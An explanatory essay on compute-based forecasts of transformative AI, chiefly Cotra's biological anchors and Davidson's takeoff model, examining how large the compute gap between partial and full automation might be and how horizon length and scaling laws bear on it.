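# Compute-Based Forecasts of Transformative AI and the Gap Between Partial and Full Automation

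## What the forecasts measure

Compute-based forecasts of transformative AI predict when AI systems could do most or all of the work that people do, based on the computation needed to train them. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system (the training requirement), then works out when some organisation could afford that much. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which she wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Her main reference point was the processing speed of the human brain.

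The training requirement for AI that can do everything doesn't show how automation would progress before then. AI that can do a fifth of the work would already be worth trillions of dollars a year, and it might need far less training than AI that can do all of it, or only a little less. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) gave a best guess that AI that can do all the work would need 10,000 times as much training. The size of this gap helps determine how long people would live with a partly automated economy before full automation.

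### Training compute and effective compute

A neural network starts in a random state. Its developers train it on a very large number of examples, and after each one an algorithm adjusts the network so that it does slightly better on similar cases. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, attributes the cost of training to the size of the model and the kind of task. For example, a million tries at an hour-long task cost more than a million tries at a one-second task.

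Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP in a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of chips or, by analogy, brains. A cluster of chips running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, performs 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2023, Davidson used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the size of a training run that developers had already completed.

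Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 4 OOMs is a factor of 10,000. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 OOMs a year (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

Chips are only part of the story, since researchers also find ways to get the same performance out of less computation. Forecasters fold this into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some base year. Davidson splits physical compute further, into money and what the money buys:

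effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose that a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in the base year. Some years later it spends ten times as much on a new run, using chips that deliver four times as many FLOP per dollar, so the run uses 4 × 10²⁵ physical FLOP. The laboratory's algorithms have also improved and need only a fifth of the compute to reach a given performance. Matching the new run with the old algorithms would therefore take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The three factors multiply to 200 (10 × 4 × 5), so their orders of magnitude add to about 2.3 (1 + 0.6 + 0.7).

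The same addition works on real trends. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year (0.54 OOMs) and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 (0.17 OOMs). The sum is 0.71 OOMs a year, close to the measured growth in training compute. The match is partly luck, because the chip figure covers only the years since 2023.

Effective compute is a convenient unit, but it assumes that a better algorithm multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale, which looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a comparison by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues between the transformer, the design behind current language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Their paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier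 estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, it could account for a factor of less than 100. Better training data may also explain a good part of what is called algorithmic progress.

The forecasts express compute requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median requirement for AI that can do all cognitive work is 10³⁶ FLOP, about two billion times the compute used to train Grok 4. Nobody will ever run 2020 algorithms at that scale, so the figure cannot be tested directly. It is best read as a notional measure, and the same applies to the difference between two such figures.

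### Inside views

Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts are inside-view forecasts. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* defines an inside view as a prediction based on the details of how a process works, and an outside view as one that ignores those details and is based on similar past cases. Someone who finishes a fifth of a project each day may predict, on the inside view, that it will take five days. If all their earlier projects ended just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, the outside-view prediction is 30 days. The terms come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

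AI forecasters use both inside and outside views. In a review of the field, Epoch AI classed Cotra's report as an inside-view model and an earlier report by Davidson, on "semi-informative priors", as an outside-view one. The review's inside-view models gave earlier dates than the outside-view ones.

An inside-view forecast is only as good as its account of the process it predicts. These forecasts assume that some amount of compute would have been enough to train the system with known methods, and that progress consists of making that amount cheaper. Davidson acknowledges that his version does not separately model data or simulated training environments. If either turned out to be scarce, the forecast dates could be wrong even if the compute figures were right.

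### Where the gap begins and ends

Partial and full automation are both defined relative to a specified set of tasks. Partial automation means that AI can do a specified share of those tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value. Full automation means that it can do all of them.

Davidson's percentages refer to cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020. He counts as cognitive any part of a workflow that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does, which includes some of a plumber's work but not handling the pipe. He says AI can "readily" perform a task if firms would profit from reorganizing their work to use it and could do so within a year once they made it a priority. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Automating those tasks also requires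 enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker it would replace. Davidson acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure these percentages in practice and that the economy keeps adding new tasks.

His gap starts at 20%, which he calls "fairly arbitrary". He reasons that at 5%, a few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles could account for the whole figure, and that at 50%, AI might already be having a roughly transformative effect. He also considers measuring from the year in which output grows by 5% to the year in which it grows by 30%. Statisticians could observe those dates directly, but bottlenecks elsewhere could hold output back even as AI became far more capable.

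*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) starts instead from the point where AI has a "noticeable macroeconomic impact", without attaching a share of tasks to it. Davidson's arithmetic suggests that this point comes well before 20%. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI that took over 20% of the work would add about $10 trillion. A 5% share would add about $2.5 trillion, nearly a normal year's growth for the whole world, and economists would notice that if it arrived within a few years.

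The end points differ at least as much.

| Work | Start of the gap | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | none set | AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast |
| Karnofsky | none set | AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology |
| Davidson | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | first noticeable effect on the whole economy | full automation of the world economy, physical work included |

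Cotra's end point does not strictly require AI that can do everything. She says AI could reach it either by automating a wide range of jobs or by automating research so well that some other technology soon raises growth. She also says that models trained on short tasks could probably automate more than 5% of human labour, or make it much more efficient, but she does not calculate the gap between that level of automation and her end point.

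The size of the gap can depend heavily on the chosen endpoints. In an invented example, AI needs 10²⁹ effective FLOP to do 5% of cognitive tasks, 10³¹ to do 20%, 10³⁴ to do all of them, and 10³⁶ to do physical work as well. The gap from 20% to all cognitive tasks is then 3 OOMs, while the gap from 5% of cognitive tasks to all work is 7 OOMs. Two people could therefore report different gaps while agreeing on every fact about AI.

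Percentages of different sets of work are not directly comparable either. If physical work made up half the value of all work and AI could do none of it, then automating 20% of all work would mean automating 40% of cognitive work. Including physical work can therefore change the start of the gap as well as the end.

### From the gap to years

Once the ends are in place, the basic relation is a distance divided by a speed:

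years to cross = gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs of effective compute gained per year

| Gap | Increase in effective compute | Years at 0.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 100-fold | 4 |
| 4 OOMs | 10,000-fold | 8 |
| 10 OOMs | 10-billion-fold | 20 |

The rate of 0.5 OOMs a year is Davidson's rough average for a 4-OOM gap, before he allows for AI speeding up its own development. Recent growth has been faster, since physical training compute alone has been growing by 0.7 OOMs a year and algorithmic progress adds to that.

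Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress adds. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell about threefold a year, or 0.5 OOMs. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models released from 2023 to 2025.

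With the threefold figure, total growth is about 1.2 OOMs a year, and a 4-OOM gap takes about 3.4 years. With the sixtyfold figure, the same gap takes about 1.6 years. Neither estimate should replace the eight years in the table without some argument, because spending on the largest run cannot keep more than tripling every year for long, and Davidson's average allows for the slowdown. MIRI's figure also measures how fast developers match abilities that somebody has already reached, which may be easier than reaching new ones.

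The forecast years refer to when AI reaches a given capability. The economic effects may come later, because "readily" means that firms could rearrange their work within a year, whether or not they do.

### Uncertainty, spread and time

Davidson borrows a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI progress to a tide rising over a landscape. Each patch of land is a task, and its height is the effective compute AI needs to do that task. The water level is the effective compute of the largest training run. A forecaster may be uncertain how high a given hill is. The hills may also differ in height, in which case the water takes time to rise from the lowest to the highest. Discussions of AI timelines often confuse this uncertainty with the differences in height, partly because both are measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

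For the models she gives most weight, Cotra's median training requirement ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a model must run for each piece of training data. This range of 7 OOMs is uncertainty about the compute needed to train a single transformative model. It does not imply that easy work needs 10³¹ FLOP and hard work 10³⁸. That conclusion would require separate evidence that ordinary tasks can be learned from short training problems while the hardest tasks need long ones.

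Davidson's 4 OOMs, by contrast, are the difference between the training compute needed for AI to perform 20% of cognitive tasks and that needed to perform 100% of them. A forecaster can consistently be unsure of the requirement for AGI by 7 OOMs and fairly confident that this gap is no more than 1 OOM. Davidson points out one link between the two quantities: as long as existing AI falls short of the 20% mark, the gap must be smaller than the distance from today's largest training run to the requirement for AGI. A low requirement therefore rules out a wide gap, but a high requirement is compatible with either a wide gap or a narrow one.

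The time between partial and full automation depends on both the size of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, and how fast compute grows. An eight-year transition might mean a gap of 4 OOMs with compute growing by 0.5 OOMs a year, or a gap of 8 OOMs with growth of 1 OOM a year. A forecaster who expects a quick transition may therefore believe that the gap is narrow or that compute will grow fast.

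Erdil and Besiroglu say that slow automation would rule out economic growth of 30% a year or more only if the gaps in compute and data between partial and full automation were large. They claim that inside-view investigations, such as Cotra's and Davidson's, "do not usually support such large gaps". Do those investigations contain real evidence that the gap is small, and does their claim still hold given the later models, the criticism and the record up to 2026?

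## Cotra's 2020 estimate of training requirements

Cotra asked how much computation it would have taken, with 2020 algorithms, to train a transformative model, meaning a single neural network that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast once people ran many copies of it. Nobody had trained anything close to that, so she had no examples to extrapolate from. Instead, she used comparisons with the human brain, the only known general intelligence, and with the processes that produced it. These comparisons are called "biological anchors".

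The anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra weighted them by plausibility, combined them into one probability distribution, and estimated when an AI company could afford each amount of compute.

### From the brain to a running model

Five of the six anchors rely on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's processing speed, which he made for Open Philanthropy. In Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, he describes consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the science is far from settled.

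A number like 10¹⁵ can be reached by counting synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of them, and each fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If one firing is worth about one FLOP, the brain performs between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The assumption of one FLOP per firing is the weak point, because nobody knows how much of what happens at a synapse matters for thinking.

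Cotra took 10¹⁵ as her central figure for the brain and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. She treated the computation needed to run a model as similar to energy use and chose the low end of that range.

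Cotra's unit is FLOP per *subjective* second. Epoch AI's summary of her report explains that a subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a language model). A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person and uses a thousand times the brain's FLOP per second therefore uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

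The next step is to estimate the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In ordinary neural networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. Cotra expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, based on how often synapses fire and how fast people read, speak and react. Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on 3 × 10¹⁴, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020.

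### The training formula

The neural-network and genome anchors share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- **F** is the model's running cost in FLOP per subjective second, with a central value of 10¹⁶.
- **H** is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must run for each data point. Roughly, it is how long a trainer must wait to see whether a change to the model has helped.
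- **P** is the number of parameters.
- **K** and **α** describe how the need for data grows with the size of the model. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points. In a worked example Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

In the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the median H is 8.8 hours, or about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, P^0.8 is 3.8 × 10¹¹, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, about two per parameter. At 8.8 hours each, they total 2 × 10¹⁹ subjective seconds, or 650 billion years. Running the model for that long at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second takes 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

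Cotra's own median for this anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of that. She combined probability distributions for all the inputs, whereas this calculation multiplies single central values. The difference is small on a scale that spans 13 OOMs.

The training estimate is more sensitive to errors in F, the brain estimate, than to errors in H. A thousandfold change in H changes the training estimate by a factor of a thousand. An error in F has a larger effect because a model that uses more compute to run also has more parameters and so needs more data. With α = 0.8, a tenfold error in F becomes a 63-fold error in training FLOP. If the true figure for the brain were 10²¹ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith thought unlikely but did not rule out, the training requirement would rise by almost 11 OOMs.

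### The anchors and their weights

| Anchor | What Cotra took as the guide | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | brain-like running cost, data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | brain-like running cost, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
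| Long-horizon network | data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Secondary accounts give different figures. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short- and long-horizon anchors and puts their medians at 10³² and 10³⁷.

Cotra's **lifetime** estimate starts with a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, to 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because machines already needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. A later adjustment raised the estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP.

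**Neural networks.** The three network anchors together carry 65% of the weight and differ only in H. Cotra called the long-horizon version a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. She reasoned that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, which existing training methods did not achieve. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so a trainer might have to wait that long to see whether a model had it. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought human feedback, and training on shorter steps that add up to long tasks, would probably cut the wait by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

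**Genome.** The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so evolution searched over something much smaller than a brain. If researchers could do the same, a model would need 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters instead of 3 × 10¹⁴, and far less data. Cotra doubted that they could build such a compact design soon. She also tested the idea on the smaller problem of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. By her formula, training an ordinary network of 3 × 10⁹ parameters on hour-long data points would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. With a genome-sized parameter count and one data point per parameter, training would have cost only a few million dollars, and researchers had tried without success. She found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how little of the training has to be long-horizon.

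**Evolution.** About 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor performed about 10,000 FLOP per second, like a nematode worm, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any one time, which gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. This total excludes the bodies and environments that a simulation of evolution would have to include along with nervous systems. Cotra expected researchers to improve on natural selection, which works with noisy signals and needlessly large populations, but she did not lower the estimate, to allow for things she might have missed. She put the chance that this would be too little at 10%, and said that 25% would also be defensible.

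She then adjusted all the distributions to account for the training runs companies had already done. AlphaStar, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that had been enough for a transformative model, somebody would presumably have built one. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷, by less at higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and had little effect on the others.

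The weights can be used to approximate the median of the combined distribution. In order of increasing compute, the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors add up to 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. This puts the overall median near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, though only approximately, because the distributions overlap. At the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that Cotra thought a well-run project might get in 2020, a training run of that size would have cost $300,000 trillion.

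### From a requirement to a date

The date depends on three trends: cheaper computation, larger budgets and better algorithms. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects the passages where Cotra justifies her assumptions about each.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that a company would spend $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. The largest technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow up to half their market value of close to $1 trillion. She capped long-run spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, citing the Manhattan and Apollo projects as precedents.

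Cotra started her estimate of algorithmic progress from a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of 2 to 3.5 years for transformative AI, because researchers can't work on it directly as they can on a narrow benchmark. Hadshar cites a later Epoch AI estimate of nine months, based on historical data, but Cotra's figure covers 2025 to 2100, and nobody can yet say how accurate it is.

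The table below shows a rough version of the calculation, assuming that better algorithms halve the compute needed for training every three years. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Affordable FLOP, in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5 billion | 10-fold | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $100 billion | 100-fold | 3 × 10³² |
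| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $500 billion | 1,000-fold | 2 × 10³⁵ |

By 2050 spending has reached its cap of 1% of US GDP, which is about $500 billion if the economy grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020. Affordable compute passes the lifetime median by 2030 and the short-horizon median by 2040. It passes the medium-horizon median and the middle of the whole distribution a few years before 2050.

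Cotra's full model used the complete distributions and let algorithmic progress differ by anchor. It gave a probability of about 8% that the required compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It counted the 10% of cases in which every anchor is too low as "not this century". According to Epoch AI, the model crossed 50% in 2052, and Cotra gave her median as 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

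Cotra's training requirements can give a much later date when combined with other forecasts of prices and spending. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about some of her inputs. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years, while Cotra assumed 2.5 years for each. When Hadshar put their figures into Cotra's model and left the anchors unchanged, the median moved from about 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of the slower growth in spending.

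In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had overestimated hardware prices. She had based them on a chip that was about to become obsolete, and its replacement delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and they were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed, rather than the third she had assumed. Together these corrections make computation about 6 to 14 times cheaper. In the table above, affordable compute grows tenfold in about three and a half years during the 2040s, so cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps four of the ten years, and the rest must have come from other changes in her views. A fall in technology shares had also made her less confident of a $1 billion training run by 2025, which favored a later median.

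### What the report implies about partial automation

Cotra modelled one threshold, so the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors reflect her uncertainty about the compute needed to train a single model, as does the narrower range between the neural network anchors. Her calculation does not include how much of the economy AI would automate before reaching that threshold.

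Cotra also discussed weaker systems. She thought short-horizon networks could largely take over work that makes up more than 5% of all labour, including customer service, scheduling, copy-editing, routine coding and repetitive factory jobs such as tying knots. All of this work splits into short tasks for which a developer can supply data or build a training environment. For customer service, she described training a language model on internet text, then on transcripts of calls, and then improving it with ratings from customers and supervisors. But she never estimated how large these networks would be or how many FLOP training them would take, so there is no lower figure to subtract from the requirement for transformative AI.

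The upper end is also imprecise. Cotra allowed that a model might lack some long-horizon skills and still count as transformative, because people might compensate for its weaknesses and get enough value from it. In that case, her threshold lies below full automation, and she did not model the remaining gap.

Two other parts of the report assume that AI will matter economically before the threshold. One is the adjustment for what companies had already done. Cotra objected to the lifetime anchor partly because it implied that growth would jump from 3% to 30% "without first passing through intermediate levels of growth". She expected AI close to the threshold to be earning a great deal already, and AI in 2020 was not. She stopped adjusting at 10²⁷ FLOP, 4 OOMs above AlphaStar. A run of that size would have cost about $10 billion at 2020 prices, and her cut-off reflects what a company might have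 been willing to pay, so the 4 OOMs are not an estimate of the gap between partial and full automation.

The other is the spending forecast, in which budgets of $100 billion by 2040 depend on AI companies becoming a larger part of the economy and borrowing against that success. This assumes that their products do valuable work. Karnofsky goes further, suggesting that AI short of the threshold might earn enough money, or help researchers make computation cheap enough, for the decisive training run to happen sooner. Cotra's model has no such feedback, because its spending path is fixed in advance.

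Cotra therefore expected partial automation to come before the threshold but did not specify how far before. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that her report does not support a large gap between the two, but it does not support a small gap either.

### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AI Timelines*. He argued that brains, evolution and machine-learning systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one uses is almost no help in predicting how much another will need. He also pointed out that Hans Moravec had compared computers with the brain in 1988 and expected human-level machines around 2010. Scott Alexander's review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* in Astral Codex Ten, paraphrases Yudkowsky as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish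 another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

Cotra's defenders have two replies. Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly declined to make. She claimed only that training one enormous model with 2020 methods would probably be enough to produce transformative AI, not that developers would build it that way. Alexander's review adds, in an extract archived as *Moore's Law*, that discovering a better approach can count as algorithmic progress, since it means doing something already possible with less compute. On that view, the anchors already allow for new ideas. However, an idea that saved 10 OOMs of compute would also count as algorithmic progress, and Cotra's smooth halving times do not describe discoveries of that size.

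The comparison with brains could also be tested in one way in 2020. By Cotra's estimates, the models of the day should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice. She found this "not obviously inconsistent" with what the models could do. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy intern who tried to check this and concluded that AI systems could probably match the most impressive abilities of honeybees. This is weak evidence, since language models and bees do almost none of the same things, but the test might have revealed a mismatch of many orders of magnitude.

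In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky conceded most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method. Training a brain-sized network by brute force is a wasteful way to get to transformative AI. If it would work, the date at which somebody could afford it is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, and a cleverer method would arrive sooner. This makes the anchors more useful for answering people who think transformative AI is centuries away than for choosing between 2030 and 2050. The limit is soft because it holds only if 2020 methods would have worked at some affordable scale.

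Davidson caps the gap between partial and full automation at the distance from the largest training run to the final requirement. Between AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, that distance is more than 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Nobody in the debate proposes a gap that wide, so the cap does little to constrain estimates.

The blogger nostalgebraist also objected that the forecast depends heavily on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips. Going by the table of affordable compute, if prices had stayed at their 2020 level, and budgets and algorithms had improved as Cotra assumed, the largest affordable run in 2050 would be 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, well short of the medium-horizon anchor. In passages that Hadshar quotes, Cotra herself had called the hardware forecasts the numbers in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", and said that she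 had interviewed no hardware experts and trusted the forecast only to about 2040. The objection is sound for the forecast's dates, since slower hardware progress would spread the same gap over more years, but it does not affect the training requirement or any gap measured in OOMs.

Other critics have objected to averaging the anchors. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticized Cotra's "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. An average makes sense when several noisy methods measure the same thing, but the lifetime and evolution anchors rest on incompatible accounts of what training is. For example, worms account for nearly all of the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP, and it is hard to see what their computations have to do with human intelligence.

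Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the medium-horizon anchor alone would give nearly the same date. The weights are consistent with this. If only the three neural-network anchors are kept, the halfway point of their combined weight still falls inside the medium-horizon distribution, slightly below its median. But this shows only that the result is robust to the choice of weights. All three anchors use the same brain estimate and scaling formula, so an error in either would shift all three together, and averaging would not correct it.

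In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and being right about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger training runs would keep producing more capable systems. He also credits her with the idea of time horizons, which is now in common use. His critics answered that the purpose of a forecast is to be accurate, and that her careful modeling had made a poor date look well supported. They added that her framework left out the gains developers had found from letting models compute for longer when answering a question. Defenders replied that this soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, which leaves larger training runs as the main route to general ability.

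Both sides are partly right because they are judging different parts of the method. Alexander's praise is mostly for the claim that compute drives progress, which doesn't depend on comparing models with brains. The anchors are estimates of how much compute a transformative model requires, and the boom has not tested them. A forecaster can keep Cotra's method for estimating when a given amount of compute will become affordable and replace the anchors with another estimate of the compute required.

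## Whether longer tasks need far more training

Although Cotra did not calculate a gap, one of her inputs could imply a large one. Suppose AI can learn the easiest fifth of cognitive work from exercises lasting a few seconds, but can learn the rest only from exercises that run for weeks before anyone can tell whether it did well. Training on the long exercises would then take far more compute than training on the short ones. This is the strongest argument from the compute-based models for a wide gap between partial and full automation, and AI progress since 2023 gives some evidence about whether it is right.

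### Horizon length as a source of a gap

That input is horizon length, the H in her training formula, which sets how long the model must run for each data point. The number of data points doesn't depend on H, so the training requirement rises in proportion to H.

Davidson used this to show how a large gap could arise. If training with a 10-second horizon is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks, but performing all of them takes a one-month horizon, the gap is about 5.4 OOMs, because a month is about 260,000 times as long as 10 seconds. With Cotra's central values for a brain-like network, the training requirement would rise from 6.5 × 10³¹ to 1.7 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs is lower because other evidence pointed to smaller gaps.

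The example assumes that every data point in the second training run lasts a month. Cotra gave several reasons to doubt this. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, for instance, but OpenAI's Dota-playing system became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. A model might learn most of what it needs from short data points and use long ones only for the few skills that require them, in which case the compute needed would depend on the average horizon.

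The table applies this idea to Davidson's example, with 10-second data points making up the rest of the training data.

| Share of data points that last a month | Average horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 days | 5.4 OOMs |
| 10% | 3 days | 4.4 OOMs |
| 1% | 7 hours | 3.4 OOMs |
| 1 in 30,000 | 100 seconds | 1.0 OOM |

Cotra gave 10% and 1% as examples of what the share might be if long-horizon skills account for most of the training compute. The last row is based on her suggestion that the size of the human genome might indicate how much a model has to learn over long horizons. By her formula, a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ data points, 1/30,000 as many as the brain-sized network needs.

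Cotra also considered a model in which a fraction *q* of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, an increase of 5.2 OOMs. Nobody has measured *q*, yet it can change the training compute needed by about as much as Davidson's whole example. She began her investigation leaning towards the view that long-horizon training would dominate, and ended it very uncertain.

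She expected developers to need years to build the tools for shortening horizons, so she thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. This complicates any gap expressed in terms of 2020 algorithms. If developers found a way to teach month-long work through one-minute exercises, that would count as 4.6 OOMs of algorithmic progress, a jump that a smooth halving time doesn't capture.

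### An upper bound from prediction error

Another way to link compute to task length, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, starts from how well a language model predicts text and makes no use of the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, asked how much training a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its work from a person's. Besiroglu also co-wrote the argument that inside-view studies do not usually support large gaps.

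A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss measures how low a probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write. The rest, called excess loss, measures how far the model's predictions differ from human text. It also measures how much evidence each token gives a judge, on average, about whether a person or the model wrote the text.

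Suppose the excess loss is 0.01 per token, in natural-logarithm units. Being 90% sure requires odds of 9 to 1, or about 2.2 units of evidence, which an ideal judge would get from roughly 200 tokens. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a "slowdown" factor. With a slowdown of 50, a person would need about 10,000 tokens. They call the number of tokens *k*.

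Chess illustrates the idea. If a grandmaster needed 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program would be hard to identify in a single game, since most games end sooner. It would probably also play about as well as a grandmaster.

Scaling laws supply the link to compute. The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, gives the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data as

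loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the unavoidable part and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For a compute budget C, the best choice of N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best choice of D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these into the formula makes both excess terms shrink at the same rate, as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Since *k* is inversely proportional to the excess loss, it grows as C^(αβ/(α+β)).

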